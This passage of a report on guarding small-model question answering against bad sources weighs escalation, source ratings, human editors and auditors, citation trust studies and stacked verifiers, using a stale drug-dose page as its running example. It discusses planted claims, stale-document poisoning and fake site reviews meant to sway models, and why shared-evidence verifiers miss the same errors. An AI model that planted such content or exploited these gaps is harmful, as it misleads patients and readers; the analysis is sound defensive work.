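The figures so far leave out what happens after a rejection. If the large model then writes a new answer from scratch for 12 units, reviewing an escalated answer takes 10 + 12*r* units on average, where *r* is the share it rejects. A direct answer takes 12 units, which is less than this average when *r* is above one in six. In the table's middle case of escalation, the reviewer rejects at least 48 of 150 answers, or 32%, so having the large model answer those questions without a review would take fewer units. A better escalation signal sends the reviewer a larger share of wrong answers, which weakens the case for reviewing instead of answering. A reviewer that corrects the answer in the same step avoids most of the 12 units for a new answer, but it starts from the small model's draft and may keep some of its mistakes.

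The threshold is lower for operators who review everything. Their total is 11 + 12*r*, so the arrangement costs more than using the large model for every question if the rejection rate is above one in twelve. It is also slower, because the reviewer can't start until the small model has finished. Some operators chose a small model to keep questions on their own machines, which they can't do if they send every question to an outside reviewer.

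An operator who has a large model answer directly still needs to control its sources. Leading commercial chatbots cited pink slime sites in NewsGuard's audit. The operator also gives up the second opinion, which is worth less if the two models share many errors.

### Rating sources in advance

A large model can also review sites before anyone asks a question. Suppose it uses 50 units on each of 2,000 sites to look up the owner, read a sample of articles and search for what others have said about the site. The total is 100,000 units, or 0.1 per question over a million questions, compared with 1.5 for escalating 15% of the answers and 10 for reviewing all of them. With fewer than about 67,000 questions, escalation would use fewer units.

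Research on credibility ratings suggests that the model needs more than a site's domain name, as the Lyme disease charity shows, and more than its homepage. The model should also be allowed to answer that it doesn't know. A person can then check the sites it couldn't rate, along with any rating that would add a site to the allowlist or remove one. It is feasible to check 2,000 ratings by hand, but not a million answers. The operator can also publish the ratings so that a site's owner or readers can object.

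A mistake in a stored rating affects every later question that involves the site, while a mistake in a fresh review affects only one. A political skew in the ratings would apply to every answer. Stored ratings also go out of date when a site changes owners, and they don't cover a site that appeared last week. Yang and Menczer warn that somebody could publish fake reviews of news sites to influence what models learn about them. A model that searches for a site's reputation could find the same fakes.

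Stored ratings and escalation can work together. In the dose example, ratings made in advance would put the regulator far above the forum and the blogs, so the software could drop the lower-rated pages without calling the large model. The two remaining pages, both from the regulator, would give different limits, so the software could then escalate the question to the large model.

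## Checking by people

The large model that receives the escalated tarvexin question may still be unable to tell which of the regulator's two pages is in force. A pharmacist could phone the regulator and ask. People can use evidence that never went online, and an operator can hold them responsible for their decisions. But people are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes.

### Four roles

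What a person can catch depends on when they look and what they have in front of them.

| Role | What they see | What they don't see | Last chance to stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator, who vets sources in advance | Sites or documents, with time to research the publisher | The question and the answer | Before the system retrieves the source |
| Editor, who approves an answer before release | The question, the draft and the cited pages | Pages that the draft doesn't cite | Before anyone reads the answer |
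| Auditor, who samples answers afterwards | Many answers, so one page behind several errors may stand out | Answers outside the sample | Later answers only, unless the operator can contact people who got the wrong one |
| Reader, who follows a citation | The answer, its links and their own circumstances | How the system chose the pages | Before acting on the answer |

In the dose example, a curator could remove the regulator's 2019 page if they noticed it. An editor could stop the 40 mg figure from reaching the nurse, but the nurse might not have time to wait for approval. An auditor might find the error a week later, after the patient has taken the drug. The nurse knows the patient best, but if she follows the link to the 2019 page, she will find the same 40 mg figure as in the answer.

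### What the Icelandic reviewers could judge

Five people reviewed answers that the Evrópuvefur system had written but not released. They scored the answers, edited 103 of them and marked those ready for publication. Einarsson and colleagues call the reviewers domain experts. All five were social-science students at the University of Iceland (three master's, one doctoral and one undergraduate).

Reviewers earned ISK 1,500, about €10.45, per reviewed answer. At that rate, the study's 551 evaluations would cost about €5,800, and approving 1,000 answers a day would cost more than €10,000 daily. Einarsson and colleagues say this kind of review does not scale to live answering.

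They also measured how often the reviewers agreed. Two reviewers who tick "yes" almost every time will usually agree even if neither reads the answer, so agreement statistics, such as the kappa in the neurology study, subtract the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 estimate chance agreement differently. If a share π of all verdicts is "yes", Fleiss' kappa uses π² + (1 − π)², the probability that two verdicts picked at random match. Gwet's AC1 uses 2π(1 − π), which is small when verdicts are lopsided, on the assumption that the reviewers were then seldom guessing.

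Reviewers agreed 73.5% of the time on whether an answer was free of hallucinations, but kappa and AC1 give very different coefficients for that agreement. The published coefficients imply that about seven in eight verdicts were "yes". With that share, chance agreement is 78% under kappa and the coefficient is −0.21, which would indicate that reviewers agreed less often than expected by chance. Under AC1, chance agreement is 22% and the coefficient is 0.66.

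| Criterion | Same verdict | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate scope | 87.8% | 0.83 |
| Factually accurate | 75.6% | 0.61 |
| Sources relevant | 75.6% | 0.53 |
| Answers the question | 65.9% | 0.39 |
| Publishable with minor edits | 63.0% | 0.29 |

The reviewers agreed least on whether an answer was publishable, which is the decision an editor has to make. They gave different verdicts on 37% of the answers, so publication would often have depended on who reviewed the answer. Some of this disagreement may be about how much rewriting counts as "minor" and have little to do with the facts.

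These figures are tentative because the reviewers mostly worked on different answers. The software gave priority to answers nobody had reviewed yet, so only 82 of the 449 had more than one reviewer, and any two reviewers had only 11 to 22 answers in common. The 95% interval for the 63% is roughly 53% to 73% from sampling error alone, and one unusually strict reviewer could shift the figure further. The evidence on source flags is even weaker, because most flags are one student's opinion and two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers.

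Bad sources were hard to spot from the text of an answer. Of the web answers with a flagged source, 73% read well in Icelandic and 90% answered the question, compared with 83% and 93% of the other web answers. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 65 flagged answers, a modest real difference could easily have gone undetected.

Reviewers judged far fewer of the flagged answers publishable (47% against 81%). Einarsson and colleagues take this as a sign that editors catch part of the problem when they judge an answer as a whole. But the same person flagged the source and gave the verdict in one pass, so the gap doesn't show that an editor who never opened the links would have noticed anything.

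Flags also apply to one source at a time, so an answer could cite only acceptable sources and still present only one side of the debate. Einarsson and colleagues propose scoring balance separately. They can't rule out that specialists in European affairs share views about the EU that affect which outlets they distrust. A second reviewer from the same department might not correct for that.

### How citations affect trust

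Most readers have less time and background than these students, and experiments suggest that links reassure them even when the links are bad. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers had zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations increased trust further. One citation increased trust about as much as five.

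The participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. Holding the mouse over a link to see its address was enough to count as a check. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't, perhaps because doubt had prompted them to check.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Broken or invented links raised trust about as much as valid ones. Links raised trust more among people with less education. The study measured trust, which matters less to an operator than whether people accept wrong answers.

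In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions that most people get wrong unaided. They had help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time.

| What came with the wrong answer | People who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 82.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 76.9% |

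Showing people sources alone reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points, but adding an explanation, as chatbots normally do, removed most of that benefit. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, people got the question right 30.3% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% if it was consistent.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Although the sources were mostly accurate, people who opened one when the assistant was wrong answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open a source, so opening it may not account for the whole difference.

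That test also favoured readers, because the links led to the correct information when the assistant had got it wrong. A link to Blog A would only have confirmed the 80 mg figure.

### Labels, warnings and haste

An operator could try to help readers by labelling answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The wrong version of the drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

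People rated the accuracy of chatbot answers shown in screenshots on a five-point scale, giving correct answers an average of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Adding source labels made no significant difference. Among people who were shown the chatbot's confidence level, answers marked as high-confidence scored 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, so the marking changed the ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. These are first impressions, since people could not click anything in the screenshots, but they suggest that people notice little on their own.

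A label of high confidence may also discourage people from checking. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues took such a label to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Li and Aral found that highlighting the model's confidence in each passage made people trust the whole answer less, even where the highlighting signalled high confidence. This general loss of trust doesn't help readers find which sentences are wrong.

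Labels about authorship may distract readers too. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people trusted comments much more if a label attributed them to a human. Readers' confidence dropped slightly when a comment contained a logical fallacy, but the drop was statistically significant only when there was no label. This is weak evidence that the labels distracted readers, because the drop was small and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

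None of these experiments varied how much time people had. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would probably skip the sources if she was in a rush. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who opened a source spent about two minutes on a question, twice as long as those who didn't. A busy nurse might not have the extra minute.

### How many people click

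The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 1,000 people in the UK. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that 26% of the ChatGPT users surveyed said they would click at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and, according to The Brussels Times, 41% for a search without AI.

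Publishers lose revenue when people don't visit their sites, so the association has an interest in low numbers. Respondents also reported what they intend to do, which people can't always predict. The Brussels Times describes these clicks as a way of verifying information, but Reeves doesn't say that, and many people presumably click because they want to read more. The question about media links leaves out links to a drug regulator or a parliament.

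Independent research suggests that many people don't click through to the sources behind AI answers. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covers six countries, a third of people said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is stronger evidence because it used American adults' browsing records rather than people's own accounts. It found that people clicked on fewer links when a search page included an AI summary.

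The publishers' survey also found that about a third of users saw no need to click on a citation if they completely trusted the source. Users might therefore check an outdated page from a respected regulator less often than a blog post.

### Whether expertise helps

Experts also miss errors when they check AI output. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

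Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong, though rating an image is different from judging a source.

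Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to check. Expertise may therefore help most when the expert can quickly find independent evidence. For example, a pharmacist with a current formulary can check an answer much more easily than one who has only the links in it.

### Auditing a sample

An auditor doesn't hold up any answers, so they can take longer over each one. If 2% of answers rest on a bad source, each random check has a 98% chance of finding nothing, and *n* checks find at least one bad source with probability

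1 − 0.98ⁿ

This gives 87% for 100 checks and 95% for 149. At the Icelandic rate of pay, 149 checks would cost about €1,560. But the formula holds only if the auditor recognises every bad source. An auditor who recognises only half of them would have a 63% chance of finding at least one in 100 checks, and would need 299 checks to reach 95%.

Auditing past answers prevents further errors only if the operator acts on what the audit finds. Suppose the service answers 10,000 questions a month, and 200 of the answers rest on bad sources. Checking 100 answers will find two of the bad ones on average, and people have already received all 200. If one of those two came from an outdated page that caused 50 of the errors, removing the page prevents more of the same, and a log of the sources behind each answer would let the operator trace and correct the other 49. If every error came from a different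 page, the operator can fix only the two that the auditor found.

A small audit also measures the error rate poorly. If 2 of 100 answers are bad, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%, and if none are, it could still be about 3%.

Auditors can find more errors by concentrating on risky answers, which they can identify with the same signals that trigger escalation to a larger model. Suppose these signals flag 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, including 120 of the 200 bad ones, and the auditor splits 100 checks equally between flagged and unflagged answers.

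| Group | Answers | Bad answers | Checks | Bad answers found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 50 | 6.0 |
| All others | 9,000 | 80 (0.9%) | 50 | 0.4 |

The audit now finds more than six bad answers instead of two. However, 6.4 in 100 overestimates the overall error rate, because risky answers make up a larger share of the sample than of all answers. To correct for this, the operator has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all answers, which gives 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 0.9%, or about 2%.

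Even the weighted estimate is unreliable, because fifty checks on the other answers will find no errors 64% of the time, and the estimate then drops to about 1.2%. An auditor who stopped checking those answers would never learn about errors that the risk signals miss. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* suggests that a model could help choose cases for human review. Because models share errors, part of the sample should still be random.

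### Whether approval becomes a formality

An editor who must approve hundreds of drafts a day may start approving them unread. The operator would then pay for a check that delays answers without improving them, and the nurse might trust an answer more because a person had approved it. Biro and colleagues' experiment suggests this worry is realistic.

Records from real clinics are less discouraging. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians used few AI drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they sent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts.

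These records are good evidence that clinicians don't approve everything, but poor evidence that they catch false claims. A draft can go unused without anyone finding an error in it, since the New York system wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no response. Edits don't show that clinicians checked the facts either, because the drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies and many edits may have been cuts.

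How an operator sets up the task probably matters. An editor could answer a narrow question, such as "Is this the regulator's current limit for severe kidney disease?", instead of deciding whether a draft is publishable. The software could show the relevant passage beside the claim, with its publisher and date. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts like this because they made checking easier. For the most dangerous questions, a pharmacist could look up the limit before seeing the draft, so the draft's figure couldn't influence the search. That takes nearly as long as answering the question without AI, so it makes sense only for a small share of answers.

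Better drafts would also leave editors more time to check the facts. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researcher Preum warns against doctors "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes". The Dartmouth researchers found that adapting a model to each doctor's writing style improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. But a draft in the doctor's own style might be easier to approve without thinking, so less editing doesn't necessarily mean better checking.

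An operator can plant errors in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, to test whether editors still check what they approve. Suppose it adds 20 drafts with known errors to the queue each month and uses software to block their release. An editor who catches six of them is stopping about 30% of such errors, although with only 20 drafts the true figure could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Some of the planted drafts should cite a real but outdated page, because an editor who only compares the draft with its source will approve them.

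## Combining controls and finding the errors they share

The value of a second or third control depends on whether it can catch errors the others miss. If an editor and a verifier both read only the cited page, using both takes more work than using one but doesn't stop any more of the errors that come from that page.

### What each control can catch

The table shows what each control can catch in principle. It covers only claims that the answering model copied correctly from a bad page, not ones it made up. A supersession check looks up whether a newer document has replaced the retrieved one.

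| Control | Honest error | Stale claim | Slanted claim | Planted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist or curated corpus | Some, by excluding careless sites | Few, because good sites keep old pages | Some, by excluding known advocates | Most, because planters seldom control a permitted site |
| Source weights and independent confirmation | Many, if other sources got it right | Few, because reliable sources may repeat the old fact | Some, if the search returns several sides | Many, if most of the sources are genuine |
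| Verifier reading the cited page | None | None | None | None |
| Verifier with its own search | Many, if a correct page exists | Some, if it finds the newer page and compares dates | Some, if it looks for omitted facts | Many, unless planted pages dominate the topic |
| Larger reviewer model | Some, if it knows the subject | Some, if it receives dates | Some, from one-sided wording | Some, if the claim is implausible |
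| Expert with a reference work | Most | Most, if the reference work is current | Some, since experts can share a view | Most, with time to trace the source |
| Date or supersession check | None | Most, if the records are complete | None | None |

The cited page supports all of these claims, so a verifier that reads only that page catches none of them. The verifier in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) can miss an error even when it has every retrieved page, if incorrect passages consistently support that error. *FVA-RAG* (2025) proposes treating the first answer as a hypothesis and searching for evidence against it. This should help most with slanted and planted claims, since a page's text won't show what its author left out.

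### Why catch rates don't multiply

Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for stacking protections in case one fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten protections each fail one time in ten, and an accident happens only when all ten fail. The chance of an accident is then one in ten billion, but only if the failures are independent.

Suppose 100 false claims are checked by three controls in turn, and each control stops 70 of them when tested alone. If their misses are independent, 2.7 claims get through all three (100 × 0.3³). Now suppose none of the controls can detect 20 of the claims, and each stops 87.5% of the other 80. Each control still stops 70 claims when tested alone, but about 20 get through all three.

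| Controls in the stack | False claims left, independent misses | False claims left, 20 invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 20.0 |

The extra controls also block true claims. Suppose 900 true claims enter the same stack, and each control blocks 5% of those that reach it. With 20 invisible falsehoods, the second and third controls together block about 10 more false claims and about 83 more true ones.

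An operator therefore can't work out a stack's catch rate from separate tests of its parts. It has to feed in known false claims at the start and count how many reach the reader. It should also record which control stopped each of the others. In the example, the second control stops 70% of all false claims but only 29% of those that the first one missed (8.75 of 30), which shows that the two share a weakness. The test claims should include all four kinds, because a test using only planted falsehoods would not reveal a weakness against stale pages.

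### Where shared errors come from

Often all the checks use the same documents. *FinVeriQA* (2026) measured how this affects error detection on financial questions by putting wrong values into the evidence. When Mistral-7B answered from corrupted evidence, a check using that same evidence flagged 35% of its answers, and a check using evidence from a separate origin flagged 77%. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, the rates were 68% and 90%. With both models, the shared-evidence check caught no errors that the independent check missed.

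Two verifiers that read the same passages can also wrongly reject the same claims. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory and GPT-4.1-mini check each claim against European guidelines. Running this three times with each of four retrieval methods produced 1,920 answers. GPT-4.1-mini made 606 rejections, but a manual audit found that 235 of the rejected claims agreed with the guidelines. When GPT-5.4 judged those 235 claims from the same passages, it also rejected 113 (48%), compared with only 3.7% of a sample of claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted. The 235 were probably harder to judge than most, which may explain much of the difference, but GPT-5.4's agreement was still weak evidence that a rejection was correct.

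The same study shows how easily an evaluation can leave out the errors that a control misses. A physician reviewed 100 accepted claims, and the researchers used the results to estimate that 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 95 to 963). The verifier had caught 284 genuine errors, so on the central estimate it missed more than it caught. Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in only 1.7% of final answers, but that figure counts only claims the verifier was still rejecting at the end. The pipeline rewrites only rejected claims, so most of the 452 presumably stayed in the answers, which would be almost one wrong claim for every four answers.

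A single list maintainer can cause shared errors too. Suppose the clinic uses one company's ratings to draw up its allowlist, weight the permitted sources and brief the reviewer model. If the company overrates a site, the error will affect all three controls. Maintainers can also be wrong about what their own collection contains. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested a system on five public documents and found that its index also held a few internal ones, probably left over from an earlier study. Two of the reference answers used for grading came from those internal documents.

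Related models tend to make the same mistakes, and software engineers met a similar problem long before language models. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were statistically independent. In a recent experiment with programs written by language models, combining five by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

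Missing dates can cause every control to fail at once. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that outdated documents could make a model wrongly answer questions that it answered correctly without retrieval. Using dates in retrieval consistently reduced the problem, provided the dates were reliable.

### The dose limit through the whole stack

Suppose the clinic uses an allowlist, source weights, a verifier and a larger reviewer model, and the nurse can open the citation. None of these controls uses dates.

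1. The allowlist admits only the regulator's site, which removes the forum post and the blogs. Two pages remain, one giving 20 mg and the other 40 mg.
2. Both pages have the same publisher, so they get the same weight. The 2019 page happens to match the nurse's wording slightly better and comes first, and the model answers 40 mg.
3. The verifier reads the cited page and finds the figure there.
4. The reviewer model receives both pages, but the software dropped their dates when it split them into passages. The reviewer might notice the conflict, but it has no good way to resolve it. A lenient reviewer passes the answer.
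5. The nurse follows the link and finds 40 mg on an official page.

Every control has worked as designed, and the answer is still twice the true limit.

Only one change, a supersession check, catches the outdated page. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a list of which document replaced which, and when. A document is out of date if another replaced it on or before the date the question is about. The clinic's list needs only one line for tarvexin, stating that the March 2025 page replaced the 2019 page. The software can then remove the 2019 page before the model receives it, leaving 20 mg as the only figure.

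Ordinary code should apply this rule. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Ahmed and colleagues found that stating when old evidence stopped applying helped larger models, so operators of small models have little reason to rely on it.

A rule that always prefers the newest page would be worse, because a nurse who asks what the limit was in 2020 needs the 2019 page. The software also has to store the right kind of date. *RAGnaroX* (Dornauer and Racasan, 2026) describes a local assistant that labels every passage with the time the software created it. If the clinic loaded the 2019 page yesterday, its passages would carry yesterday's date.

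The check works only if somebody keeps the record up to date. It also can't catch a misprint on the current page, because catching one would require independent evidence.

### Removing one stage at a time

Researchers can measure what a stage contributes by removing it and running the rest, which is called ablation. Many multi-stage systems have not been tested this way. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly complete pipeline built around a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model first answers from memory. If its confidence is too low, the software searches trusted sites and then, if necessary, the open web. It filters the pages, has the model write a new answer and checks each claim. If no answer passes, the system abstains.

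Gemma3 27B, acting as judge, rated the pipeline's answer above the small model's unaided one on 62% of 586 questions. But Haque and colleagues did not test the pipeline with any stage removed, so the gain could come from the trusted sites, the filter, the claim check, or searching at all. They also did not report the delay and cost of each stage.

Chong's study is much more informative. It tested all 16 combinations of four stages on 24 questions about regulations and manuals. Two large models wrote the answers. Llama 3.1 8B ran the completeness check, which looks for parts of the question that the answer missed and triggers another search for them. Another large model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.60 with none of the stages and 4.35 with all four.

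| Stage | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed from the full pipeline | Time with this stage alone (78 s with none) | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 0.71 | 0.24 | 169 s | 1–2 per round |
| Retrieval by table of contents | 0.29 | 0.05 | 107 s | None |
| Splitting the question into several searches | 0.18 | 0.26 | 115 s | 1 |
| Adding neighbouring passages | 0.02 | 0.01 | 80 s | None |

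The completeness check raised the score by an average of 0.39 across all combinations. Pipelines with the check took an average of 210 seconds, compared with 92 without it, which fits Mishra and colleagues' estimate that verifying a draft roughly doubles the time needed to generate an answer. Retrieval by table of contents raised the score by 0.30 without the check but only about 0.06 with it, perhaps because both fill the same gaps. The evidence for this overlap is weak, since the overlap shrank when other models did the scoring.

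Splitting the question had an average effect of just 0.12 over all combinations of stages, which was not statistically significant. Removing stages only from the full pipeline would have been misleading, because it would have made splitting the question look like the most valuable stage. Each configuration's score has a standard error of about 0.1. The times are noisy too. The full pipeline took 175 seconds, but the same pipeline without neighbouring passages took 230.

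A completeness check finds omissions, so Chong's results don't show that it would stop a false or outdated page. A second annotator found that the study's own answer key listed the wrong pages for four of the five documents, probably because newer editions had replaced the files. With the corrected key, retrieval by table of contents found a relevant page for 15 of the 24 questions instead of 5. An operator who tests a stack with an old answer key could misjudge retrieval in the same way, and might mark a stale answer as correct.

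Other researchers have tested fewer combinations. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) reports factual scores on engineering tasks of 55.9 with self-verification alone, 60.8 with retrieval alone and 71.4 with both. The two methods complemented each other, but outdated standards still caused 8% of the combined system's errors, even though its ranking favoured newer documents. Qian and colleagues found that correctness dropped substantially when they removed either of the stages that gather statements, although removing the NLI check had hardly affected it. In *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (2025), accuracy fell to 75% without claim extraction and to 78% without a simulated verification step.

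There is little evidence on very small models. *It's Not the Size* (2026) tested a pipeline around Gemma4 E2B on 24 tasks. The full pipeline completed 20, and the version without planning completed 19. A rate limit distorted the result for the version without verification, making it unusable.

None of these comparisons removes an allowlist, source weights or a human editor from a complete stack, and most don't report the delay each stage adds. *FinVeriQA* comes closest to the clinic's situation because it tested small models on corrupted evidence. A better test would mix all four kinds of bad claim into the search results and run every combination of controls (32 for five controls), as Chong did with retrieval stages.

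### Three designs

The right combination of controls depends on who uses the system and what it can access. The designs below are illustrations, and nobody has tested any of them as a whole.

| | Clinical assistant | Public service | Offline device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Closed corpus of guidelines | Trusted sites, then the open web | Documents from the last update |
| Protection against stale pages | Supersession record | Supersession record for official pages, visible dates for the rest | Supersession record and an expiry date |
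| Check on the answer | Verifier, then a pharmacist for disputed claims | Verifier with its own search, then a larger model for disputed claims | Small local verifier |
| If evidence is missing | Abstains and refers the nurse to a pharmacist | Abstains after both searches fail | Abstains and shows the closest passages |
| Main error left | Mistake in the corpus | Falsehood on a topic that trusted sites don't cover | Change since the last update |

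For the clinical assistant, expert time is scarcer than money. Masimov and colleagues report that answering and checking a question cost less than two US cents per run, and they recommend sending experts the claims on which two verifiers disagree. The physician found errors in 3 of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, and in 2 of the other 89. For doses, the software should withdraw a rejected claim instead of rewriting it, because rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier was still rejecting in the final answers. A pharmacist should also periodically compare the corpus with a separate formulary, because every automatic check in this design relies on the corpus.

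The public service could adopt Haque and colleagues' order of searches, but not their rule of skipping the search when the model is confident. If a small model gave the old 40 mg limit with high confidence, the system would not search for a newer one. A stale page on a trusted site can also end the search too early, because the pipeline stops at the first answer that the retrieved pages support. The supersession check therefore has to come before the trusted search. The service should also check the premise of a question. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, Haque and colleagues' system found pages about his 2022 win and confirmed a second win. Readers should be able to see whether an answer came from trusted sites or the open web, since the software searches the web when the trusted sites have nothing useful.

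An offline device cannot consult a reviewer while it runs, so people or a larger model must judge the sources before anyone loads them. The device can still be fast on good hardware. Dornauer and Racasan's assistant, using models of under five billion parameters and a powerful consumer graphics card, answered simple questions in less than 2.5 seconds. The retrieved passages supported about 86% of the claims in its four-billion-parameter model's answers to those questions, but only 63% when a question required several documents. The device should therefore answer only questions that a single passage can answer, and show that passage with its publication date. It should also stop answering dose questions after a set time without an update, say 90 days, because the regulator may have changed a limit.
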